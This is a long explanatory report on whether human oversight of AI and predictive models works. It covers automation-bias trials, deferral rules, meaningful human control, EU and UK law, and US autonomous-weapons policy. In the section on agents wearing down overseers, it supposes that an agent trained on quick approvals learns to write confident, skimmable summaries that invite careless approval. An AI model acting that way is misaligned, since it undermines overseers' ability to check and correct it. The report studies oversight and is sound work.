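The trial has other limits. Nearly half the participants reported no professional experience, though experience made no difference to the results. They heard each sound without examining the patient or seeing other test results. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline. The last block combined wrong recommendations with mismatched pictures, so their effects can't be separated. A real system would rarely go from 90 per cent to zero within 40 cases, and a slower decline might be even harder to spot.

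In both experiments, people who had to think first still did worse when the AI was wrong than people did without its advice. Forcing them to think first reduced that loss in the meal experiment, where the AI gave explanations and the participants were members of the public, but not in the heart-sound trial. A deployer should therefore test a forcing procedure on its own staff before relying on it.

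A third trial also found no overall benefit from answering first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American doctors written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Doctors scored 85 per cent when the AI answered first and 82 per cent when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI's advice was generally good and contained no planted errors, so the trial can't show which order better protects doctors from bad advice.

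The trial also showed that an AI's second opinion may not be independent if the AI can see the first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had gone first. The AI seems to have anchored on the doctor's answer. An organisation that wants two independent opinions therefore has to ensure that the person and the AI each finish before seeing the other's answer. At the dam, the operator's own estimate would never be an input to the model.

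### Nudges that depend on the case

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any of the options. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested one that told doctors which advice to examine most closely. Their trial included 72 doctors already trained to use AI. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into three of these recommendations.

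Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The rest also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating of the recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. Qazi and colleagues calculated this rating by averaging the judgements of three language models from different families.

Doctors who received the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, it was about 15 points in those cases. The true effect could be small, since the interval starts just above zero, and the preprint reporting the trial has not yet been peer reviewed.

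Unlike forcing, this nudge doesn't require the same effort every time. A doctor with limited time can accept a recommendation with a green light and spend longer on one with a red light. The nudge also adds evidence from outside the model that gave the advice, unlike the explanations in the used-car experiment. The trial can't show how much the traffic light and the general accuracy figure each contributed, though, because the doctors who received the light also received the figure.

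The result also depends on how the errors arose. The researchers added them to ChatGPT's recommendations by hand, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to make the same mistakes. When the errors are ChatGPT's own, models trained on similar text may make them too and rate them green. The dam's developer could build a similar signal by comparing the forecast with those of two other river models. The signal might catch a fault in one model, but it would stay green if all three used the same wrong rain forecast.

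A wrong green light could also increase over-reliance, because people might check the advice even less than they would with no light. The deployer therefore has to measure how often the advice shown with each colour is wrong, and stop showing the lights if the error rates differ only slightly.

### Training

In Skitka's flight simulator, students who had training on automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions but were no better at spotting problems the automation didn't announce.

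The main medical trials can't show what training adds, because they included no untrained doctors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, wrong recommendations still misled doctors who had received 20 hours of training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output, according to the trial's registration in *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar, 2025). Doctors in the nudge trial also had to have at least 10 hours of instruction, according to a copy of its registration. The nudge still helped them, so training alone had evidently left room for improvement.

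Medical schools are now trying to teach the subject earlier. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then did an exercise with a chatbot. It also notes that research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited.

The timing and type of training may matter more than its length. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which procedures applied at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias in advance. Practice with quick feedback also seems more promising than a general warning. In Li and Steyvers's dot experiment, people who got such feedback learned to reject most of an overconfident AI's wrong answers.

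Real storms are too rare to give dam operators this practice. But the owner could replay the 20 stormy nights in the log, with known faults added to some of the forecasts, and show operators the true peak after each decision. Operators could then practise on five winters' worth of storms in an afternoon. However, they might learn to recognise only the invented faults, and the next real fault could look different.

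### Do people and AI do better together?

The remedies so far all assume that a person and a model should work on the same case. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) questioned this in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. On average, as Mishra and colleagues report, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI when the AI was more accurate.

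Buçinca and colleagues note that people with AI help usually outperform people without it, even though they do worse than the AI alone. The meta-analysis uses a harder test, comparing the combination with either the person or the AI alone, whichever performs better. An organisation may not know in advance which will perform better, or may find that it changes from one kind of case to another.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the experiment in which radiologists underweighted AI predictions and treated them as independent of their own information. They concluded that, unless radiologists could correct those mistakes, it would usually be best to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist assisted by AI. They also found that radiologists made better diagnoses when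 they had the patient's clinical history.

More recent trials mostly fit this pattern, though they didn't set out to repeat either study. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, participants scored 81 per cent with an AI that was right 90 per cent of the time. Everett and colleagues had more success. Doctors who worked through the cases first improved from 75 to 82 per cent after seeing the AI's analysis, and neither group's score differed significantly from the AI's average of 87 per cent. An earlier trial with the same cases and an ordinary chatbot had found no significant improvement, so Everett and colleagues credit their system's comparison of the doctor's reasoning with the AI's. But the doctors didn't beat the AI, and they worked from written summaries, with no patient to examine.

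### Dividing the cases

If people often combine advice badly, an organisation can divide the cases between them and the model. The simplest way is selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its uncertainty is below a set limit. In the earlier example of a model that was right on 88 of 100 cases, withholding its 20 low-confidence answers would raise its accuracy on the other 80 to 95 per cent. But a person still has to decide the 20 withheld cases, and if they get only half right, total accuracy falls to 86 per cent.

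Deferral corrects this by taking the person's ability into account. Let e_M(x) be the model's expected error on case x, e_P(x) the person's expected error on the same case, and c the cost of the person's time, measured in the same units. The case goes to the person if

e_M(x) > e_P(x) + c

Otherwise, it stays with the model, even if the case is difficult.

Suppose the dam's owner had asked operators to write down their own forecasts on the 99 nights in the log, using the gauges and a phone call to the upstream dam but not the model.

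| Nights | Model's average error | Operator's average error | Who should forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 calm | 0.2 m | 0.3 m | Model |
| 20 stormy | 0.4 m | 0.3 m | Operator |

The model's average error over all the nights is 0.24 m, and the operator's is 0.30 m. Dividing the nights between them as in the table lowers the average error to 0.22 m. This comparison doesn't account for the operator's time.

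In principle, averaging the two forecasts can work better than dividing the cases. If their errors on stormy nights were independent and followed a bell-shaped curve centred on zero, a plain average would have an average error of 0.25 m, lower than either forecast's alone. Software can calculate that average without the mistakes Agarwal and colleagues found in people. The gain would shrink if both forecasts depended on the same rain forecast, because their errors would then tend to go in the same direction.

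Deferral depends heavily on the model's uncertainty estimates, which must vary from case to case and be accurate for each kind of case. The dam's general margin of 0.5 m is no use here because it is the same every night. If the model's estimated average error in storms were 0.2 m when the true figure was 0.4 m, the rule would leave every storm with the overconfident model instead of passing it on.

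The owner also needs to know how well people do without the model, but records of this stop accumulating once everyone sees the forecast first. Operators could keep these records current by writing down their own estimate before opening the forecast on some nights. Their accuracy may also change if they receive only the hardest cases, because they get tired, lose practice on ordinary ones, and may have too little time if the model hands over a case at the last moment.

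Finally, when a case is unlike any in the records, such as tonight's storm, the rule has nothing to compare, so the owner still needs a safe default.

Some forecast errors also matter more than others. A 0.3 m error is harmless when the river is 2 m below the wall but may be disastrous when it is 0.2 m below. For decisions, the owner should therefore apply the same rule to expected losses rather than to errors in metres.

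### Other reasons to involve a person

A common reply to studies like these is that there are reasons to involve a person besides average accuracy. A model that usually beats people can still fail suddenly, and a person may limit the damage. In the heart-sound trial, participants scored about 9 points below the AI in the first block and 58 points above it in the last. If the AI only ever worked as it did in the first block or failed as it did in the last, involving people would raise average accuracy as long as it failed more than about 13 per cent of the time.

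A hospital would hope to detect a broken system much sooner than that. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed to notice a failure than a doctor with a patient waiting, because they can watch for changes across thousands of cases. But even if the failure rate is below 13 per cent, an organisation might accept slightly lower average accuracy to avoid a day on which every answer is wrong.

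People may also need to keep working on cases to stay able to take over. Schlicker and colleagues warn that handing tasks to AI may erode skills, citing an observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. They suggest that making doctors give an independent answer first could help preserve those skills, even though it didn't improve accuracy in their trial and takes longer.

Some decisions also depend on values, which a more accurate forecast can't settle. The law may require a person to decide, or an organisation may want someone who can answer for the result.

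These are good reasons to involve a person, but they don't justify asking them to approve every prediction. Someone can only guard against a failure if they have evidence that doesn't come from the model, and can only stay in practice by sometimes forecasting without it. On calm nights, the dam's owner could leave the forecast to the software, which would alert the operator if the gauge departed from it. When a storm was approaching, the operator would telephone the upstream dam and record an estimate before opening the model's forecast. Experiments give little assurance that this would improve that night's decision, but it would preserve the operator's skill and provide the records needed for deferral.

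## What makes a human decision more than a formality?

A dam operator who approves every release of water may still have no real say if they see only the model's recommendation, have two minutes to respond, or expect a reprimand for disagreeing. Human authority is meaningful when a person has the ability, power and time to understand, question and change a decision. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that governments may assume a person is exercising judgement just because one is present. Seven conditions distinguish meaningful authority from a formality.

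### What the operator needs

The operator needs information that doesn't come from the model. Someone who sees only a forecast of "4.6 m" has no reason to accept or reject it, but a river gauge or a call to the upstream dam can provide one. The second source has to be independent of the model. If the model takes its starting river level from the same gauge that the operator checks, a faulty gauge will make both the forecast and the check wrong.

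Information is useful only to someone who can interpret it. If the water level between the two dams rises 20 cm before any rain has fallen, an experienced operator knows that the upstream dam is releasing water, while a newcomer might think the reading is faulty.

The operator also needs time to decide and time for the decision to take effect. Suppose rain is due at midnight and a release takes five hours to make enough room. A forecast that arrives at 6 p.m. leaves one hour to think. If the same operator looks after six dams that night, that is ten minutes for each. A forecast that arrives at 8 p.m. leaves no time, even if the operator can easily override the model.

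The operator also needs the power to override the model. The gates must respond to the operator's command without first requiring a signature from a manager who may be unavailable. Spatola asks agencies to make sure staff can use their override rights in practice.

An operator with this power may still not use it if a reasonable override can bring a penalty. Suppose the model recommends holding the water on a stormy night, when the chance of flood is 25 per cent. Releasing is the better choice, but three times out of four it will prove unnecessary and look like a waste of water. Let R be the operator's penalty for an override that proves unnecessary, and B the penalty for following the model when a flood occurs. The average penalty is 0.75R for overriding and 0.25B for following the model. An operator who thought only about blame would therefore override only if B were more than three times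 R. B may be close to zero if the operator can say "I followed the forecast".

An owner can remove this incentive with little effort by judging each override on what the operator knew at the time. The operator should still have to give a reason, because protecting every override would also protect careless ones.

Overriding a model also requires a workable alternative. If the release gates are out of service for repairs, an operator who rejects the advice to hold has no other option. A caseworker may be free to reject a risk score, but if replacing it takes a two-hour manual assessment and 30 other cases are waiting, most caseworkers would probably accept the score.

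Finally, responsibility has to match control. People have less reason to take care with a decision if they never answer for it, and if they can't change it, holding them responsible only makes them take the blame. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add that an overseer shouldn't benefit from approving the output. For example, a dam operator whose bonus depends on how much water is left to sell in August has a financial reason not to release water before a storm.

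An organisation can't make up for a missing condition by doing better on the others. For example, more training doesn't help an operator whose forecast arrives too late.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have approached the same problem through responsibility. According to *Meaningful human control* (2021), the term "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where people worried that nobody would be responsible if a weapon chose its own target and killed the wrong people. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the best-known account in a 2018 paper, *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) says they built on the work of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who tied moral responsibility to how a person's decisions come about.

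Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set two conditions. The first, tracking, requires a system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. If those reasons change, the behaviour should change too. Suppose the town opens a hospital behind the flood wall, so that a flood would cause a loss of 20 units instead of 10. At a flood risk of 7 per cent, software that recommends actions should switch from "hold" to "release". If a programmer set the loss to 10 units years ago and nobody can change it, the software will keep recommending "hold" and fail the tracking condition, even if a person approves every recommendation.

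The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for its effects. In a passage quoted in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a system without such a person is not under meaningful human control, however intelligent or responsive to reasons it is.

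That person doesn't have to be the one in the control room. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out that the account suits systems that involve many people, only some of whom need to meet the conditions. An automatic spillway gate could therefore be under meaningful human control with nobody watching it, if engineers who understood it had chosen its opening level for reasons the town would recognise. But a person who approves every recommendation without understanding any of them doesn't bring a system under control.

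The account leaves open whose reasons count. A dam operator's immediate aim may be to have the lake full by morning, while the dam exists to store water without flooding anyone. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a system can track the immediate reason perfectly and fail to track the more distant one. It also reports an argument that a system should respond to the reasons people ought to act on, not only the reasons they do act on. Under that requirement, a system does not count as controlled merely because it serves a greedy owner well. The condition also becomes harder to check, because somebody has to decide which reasons are good.

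*Epistemic Control*, which adapts the two conditions to scientific research, treats control as a matter of degree. That seems right for the dam too. Training a second hydrologist to understand the model would improve the owner's control over it, even if nobody could say exactly when control became meaningful.

### Who takes the blame?

The tracing condition can hold even when the wrong person gets the blame. For example, a hydrologist at the developer may understand the model thoroughly, but the operator may be blamed for having signed the form.

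*Moral Crumple Zones* (Madeleine Clare Elish, 2019) argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisations behind it, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. One of its cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. They took much of the blame, although the people who designed the panel had left out the information they most needed, the valve's actual position.

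Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They had full authority over the aircraft, but they had little recent practice at this kind of flying, no clear picture of what was happening, and too little time.

Elish doesn't claim that operators are never at fault. A few well-known accidents show how blame can fall on the wrong person, but not how often it does. Misplaced blame is unfair to the operator, and the accidents suggest that it also gives the organisation less reason to fix the control panel.

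Suppose the dam operator holds back water because the forecast peak is 4.6 m, but the upstream dam releases some and the river peaks at 5.1 m. An inquiry would find the operator's signature on the decision. But the assumptions log made the duty manager responsible for calling the upstream dam before every large storm. If the manager didn't call and the screen gave no warning, the operator couldn't have known about the release. Naming an owner for each assumption in advance makes it harder to shift the blame after a flood.

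### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, a tendency it calls automation bias. This applies particularly when a system supplies information or recommendations for a decision that a person takes, as decision support does. But awareness may not be enough, since warning the students in Skitka's flight simulator didn't help them notice what the computer had missed.

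When a system identifies someone at a distance from their face or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The second person adds less protection if both see the system's match before forming their own view.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support them. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears to present a serious enough risk, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

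The two articles cover competence and the power to override fairly well. Neither sets a minimum time for a decision, protects someone who overrides the system for a good reason, or expressly requires evidence from outside the system. A court could read some of this into the words "effectively" and "authority", but a deployer can't count on that. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance frameworks in general for listing what overseers must be able to do but saying little about whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision.

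These duties don't apply yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law called the Omnibus postponed them (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

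Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

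Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer. If a bank employee spends ten seconds on each automated refusal and that counts as human involvement, the applicant loses the protection of Article 22 and is worse off than if the bank had openly automated the decision. European data protection authorities have therefore advised that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

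In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that someone will repay a loan. A bank refused a woman credit after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had reached the figure. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was poor. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, neither company would have had to give her the legal protection that applies to automated decisions.

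In SCHUFA, the court placed the decision at the point where the outcome was effectively settled, even though prediction and decision are clearly distinct in theory. Applying the same test to predictive models beyond credit means finding out how often a deployer's staff reach a different result from the one the score points to, and why.

Under the United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

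The Act is also more permissive than EU law. It generally allows organisations to automate significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them put their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain where the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. British law therefore relies more on review after the decision than on human involvement before it.

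None of these data protection rules would cover the dam, because a decision to open the gates isn't based on anyone's personal data. The families behind the wall have no right under Article 22 to contest the forecast, even though they have a great deal at stake in it.

### Judgement in American weapons policy

American policy on autonomous weapons lets people exercise their judgement well before the machine acts. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't require a person to approve each target and, according to War on the Rocks, it doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

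The directive does set conditions like those at the dam. Trained operators must have an interface they can readily understand, a view of the system's status, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or get further input. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use. Exceptions include operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed ships or vehicles against sudden attacks, as long as they target objects, not people.

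War on the Rocks defends this approach, arguing that talk of a human "in the loop" implies a continuous oversight that even conventional weapons lack, since nobody can recall an artillery shell once it is fired. On this view, the judgement that matters is the one a commander makes before authorising the weapon. The argument is reasonable and fits the philosophical account, which also allows control without constant supervision. But the earlier the commander decides, the more the decision relies on a prediction of what the weapon will encounter, and the less anyone can do if that prediction is wrong.

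The directive also doesn't apply to systems that aren't weapons, so software that only recommends targets may fall outside it even when it strongly influences whom a commander attacks. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* discusses treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which would require a new definition. The reasoning resembles that in SCHUFA, since in both cases the outcome may be largely settled before the formal decision.

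The January 2023 directive appears to be still in force, though perhaps not for long. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Secretary of Defense to update it within 90 days and then review it every year, according to CSIS. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the Secretary to ask what would reduce the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ran out in early September. That month, the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна, in *США і Росія домоглися, щоб людина не перевіряла обрані ШІ військові цілі*, cited a Washington Post report that the United States was still revising its rules. American and Russian negotiators had also removed from a draft United Nations text a provision for a person to check targets chosen by AI before a strike.

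Other American documents differ on the human role. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. But military targeting guidance revised in April describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The guidance and the official's statement could both be true, since the official was describing current practice.

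### Four views of the overseer

People who agree that token oversight is useless still disagree about what to do instead. They disagree partly about accuracy, meaning how often decisions turn out well, and partly about legitimacy, meaning whether the right people made the decision in a way that those affected can accept and challenge.

| View | Claim about accuracy | Claim about legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
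| **Better tools and training** | People can learn to catch a model's errors | Someone who can catch errors can fairly answer for the result |
| **Institutional justification (Green)** | People mostly can't do what oversight policies expect | An agency must justify using the model at all, and the public must be able to reject it |
| **Automation where people do worse** | Removing the person reduces errors | People are owed a sound decision they can contest, which need not be a human one |
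| **Support for overseers' skills (Mitchell and colleagues)** | Using AI agents weakens the skills needed to oversee them | Approval without understanding isn't oversight |

Supporters of better tools can point out that many failures of oversight involved poorly designed tools. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' nudge trial reasoned better when a traffic light showed them which advice to examine, and people solving large mazes caught more errors when the explanation was easy to check. A light showing the valve's real position would have given the Three Mile Island operators a much better chance of recognising the problem. On this view, it is too early to give up on human oversight, because few organisations have seriously tried to make it work.

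In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people are largely unable to perform the oversight the policies require. He says the policies also do harm, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a flawed or controversial algorithm and shifts responsibility from the agency to front-line staff. Green would instead require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all, and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would review that case before the agency could go ahead.

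The second half of Green's argument doesn't depend on the first. Even if caseworkers caught every error in a score that predicts which parents will neglect their children, people could still object to the state scoring parents. Individual overseers can't answer that objection because their job is to check the scores. One weakness of Green's proposal is that institutions can also approve things without much thought. Another is that a review held last year can't account for tonight's gauge reading. But the proposal would shift the burden of proof to the dam's owner, who would have to show, before buying the model, that operators make better decisions with it than without it.

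Others would remove the person from decisions where human involvement makes results worse. Agarwal and colleagues came close to this for radiology when they suggested giving most cases to either a radiologist or the AI. The strongest argument for this view is that a patient whose cancer goes untreated because a doctor overruled a correct result gains nothing from the doctor's involvement. Human decisions are also not automatically fair, since two officials may treat the same case differently. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might serve people better than a right to a human one.

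This argument is most persuasive where outcomes show who was right and new cases resemble old ones. It could justify leaving the dam's forecast to software on calm nights, but it is much weaker for a storm larger than any in the log. It also depends on a measure of accuracy that everyone accepts, which many public decisions lack.

### When oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues are concerned with AI agents, which carry out many steps of a task with little direction. Their argument starts from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared in the rare emergency when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues think agents make this worse for four reasons:

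- An agent produces plans, actions and explanations faster than anyone can read them.
- It repeatedly asks for permission, until the user stops paying attention to what each request says.
- The user has handed over the work that would have built or maintained the skill to judge it.
- If the developer treats quick approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely still.

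They cite experienced programmers who assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Spatola describes a similar pattern in his own experiments. Assistance that gave direct answers was associated with greater reliance over time, and people who had come to rely on it were then worse at noticing even obvious errors.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents. A search engine returns documents for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions while a long plan is already under way. They say better explanations and logs help but aren't enough, because reading them takes the same attention and skill that are declining. A better interface also can't fix shifts that are too long or bonuses for approving more cases.

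The evidence in their position paper is uneven. Bainbridge's irony is well established, and there is good evidence that people over-rely on automated advice. The claim that using AI agents erodes the ability to oversee them depends more on users' own accounts and on early studies of related tasks. One such study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but a reduction during a task doesn't show a lasting loss of skill. A convincing test would follow the same overseers for months and measure their unaided work at the start and the end.

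Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, rotation between assisted and unassisted tasks, enforced breaks, and rewards for careful review instead of high output. These remedies are sensible even if the effect is smaller than they fear. Overseeing a river model that issues one forecast an evening is far less demanding than overseeing an agent. But the dam has only about four stormy nights a year, so operators who left all those forecasts to the model would soon have no recent practice at predicting a flood.

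### What no forecast can settle

Suppose the dam's developer has settled all disputes about accuracy by showing that the chance of a flood tonight is exactly 25 per cent if the operator holds the water and zero if the operator releases some. A release still causes a loss of 1 unit.

At that risk, releasing water is better for anyone who rates the harm from a flood above 4 units. The farmer who needs the water in August and a family living behind the wall can both understand the forecast and still disagree. The farmer might rate the harm at 3 and want to hold the water, while the family might rate it at 20 and want the water released.

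More generally, releasing the water is better for anyone who considers a flood more than 1/p times as bad as a release, where p is the probability of a flood. The farmer would release the water only if that probability were above 33 per cent, and the family if it were above 5 per cent. A better forecast can settle the disagreement on some nights. At 2 per cent, both would hold the water, and at 40 per cent, both would release it. Between 5 and 33 per cent, they would disagree however good the model was.

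Averaging their figures doesn't settle the matter either, because it treats the farmer's lost crop and the family's flooded house as if the same people bore both losses. Whether the town should pay the farmer for the water it releases is also a question of fairness, and the answer doesn't depend on the river level.

An operator alone in a control room at 7 p.m. is in a poor position to choose between the farmer's interests and the family's, and has no mandate to do so. The dam's owner or a public authority should hear from both, set the cost of a flood in advance, and publish it so that people can challenge it. Somebody would then have chosen the figure of 10 deliberately and could defend it, rather than leaving a programmer to pick it arbitrarily.

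The operator would still have real decisions to make, such as whether tonight's evidence fits the forecast and whether the published cost suits the circumstances. If 300 people are camping beside the river for a festival, a flood would be far worse than the owner assumed when setting the figure. The operator should be able to release the water for that reason alone, even if the forecast is perfect.

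## How can an organisation test whether its human oversight works?

An organisation can hold its oversight to either of two standards that Schlicker and colleagues propose. The first is that the person and the model together do better than the model alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the person would alone. Their heart-sound trial shows how the two can conflict. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI, so they failed the first standard. As the AI deteriorated, they did better than the AI but worse than people's own first answers, so they passed the first standard and failed the second.

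The choice of comparison depends on what the organisation would otherwise do. If the dam's owner could let software control the gates, adding an operator should improve the results. If the alternative is an operator with no model, adding the model must at least not make the results worse. An owner who could do either should require the operator and model together to do at least as well as the better of the two alone.

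The owner has to set the standard before the test, or it can report whatever standard its staff happened to meet. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify it afterwards as the best available. They say a checklist can confirm that staff have had training and have a stop button, but only an experiment can show whether staff catch errors. Experiments cost more, and their results may not apply elsewhere, so the paper suggests combining both methods.

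### Oversight as signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how well someone can distinguish a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to oversight by treating the model's errors as the signal. A reviewer's hit rate, h, is the share of wrong predictions they overturn, and their false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct predictions they overturn.

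Suppose a model makes yes-or-no predictions, such as "flood" or "no flood", and is wrong in a share e of cases. Overturning a wrong prediction then makes it right, and overturning a right one makes it wrong. If both mistakes cost the same, review helps only if

h × e > f × (1 − e)

If 10 of 200 predictions are wrong, a reviewer with a hit rate of 40 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent corrects, on average, 4 of the wrong predictions and overturns 9.5 of the 190 right ones. Accuracy falls from 95 to 92.25 per cent because there are 19 times as many right predictions as wrong ones, and the reviewer is only eight times as likely to overturn a wrong prediction as a right one.

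If the model were wrong 20 per cent of the time, the same reviewer would raise accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent. A useful review can therefore become harmful when the model improves, so the organisation should repeat the test after every major upgrade.

Experiments suggest that this problem is common. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) combined ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77 per cent of the time. People kept their first answer in 80 per cent of cases where the AI wrongly contradicted it, but switched in only 34 per cent of cases where the AI was right to contradict it. If nobody changed an answer that the AI agreed with, these averages imply a hit rate of about 45 per cent and a false-alarm rate of about 18 per cent. In every 100 cases, people would have corrected about 10 wrong AI answers and rejected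 about 14 correct ones. Results varied, and in some datasets people with advice did better than the AI alone.

### Unequal costs

Langer, Baum and Schlicker distinguish between a reviewer's sensitivity (how well they can tell wrong predictions from right ones) and their response bias (how readily they report an error). A common measure of sensitivity is d′ = z(h) − z(f), where h is the share of wrong predictions the reviewer reports as errors, f is the share of right predictions they report as errors, and z converts each rate into a position on a standard bell curve. The three reviewers below all have a d′ of about 1.4, but they need different amounts of evidence before they overturn a prediction.

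The last column assumes that all 200 predictions are "no flood" and that a release removes the danger. With the dam's costs, each correction saves 9 units (10 for the flood minus 1 for the release), and each spoiled prediction wastes 1 unit.

| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Corrected | Spoiled | Accuracy | Units saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 17.5% | 1% | 1.75 | 1.9 | 94.9% | 13.9 |
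| Original | 40% | 5% | 4 | 9.5 | 92.25% | 26.5 |
| Suspicious | 71% | 20% | 7.1 | 38 | 79.55% | 25.9 |

The original reviewer makes the predictions less accurate but saves the most money. An owner who looked only at accuracy would remove this reviewer and have to pay for more floods.

The opposite is true if all 200 predictions are "flood". The 4 corrections then save 1 unit each by avoiding an unnecessary release, but the 9.5 spoiled predictions lead to floods that each add 9 units of loss, for a net loss of 81.5 units. The owner should therefore measure h and f separately for each kind of prediction.

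Efforts to reduce automation bias may only make reviewers more suspicious. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) warns that people may reject too many of a system's outputs, and that the Act could give providers a reason to encourage this, because oversight is meant to reduce risk. An organisation might not notice. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that accuracy and agreement with the AI don't reveal a change in how much evidence people require.

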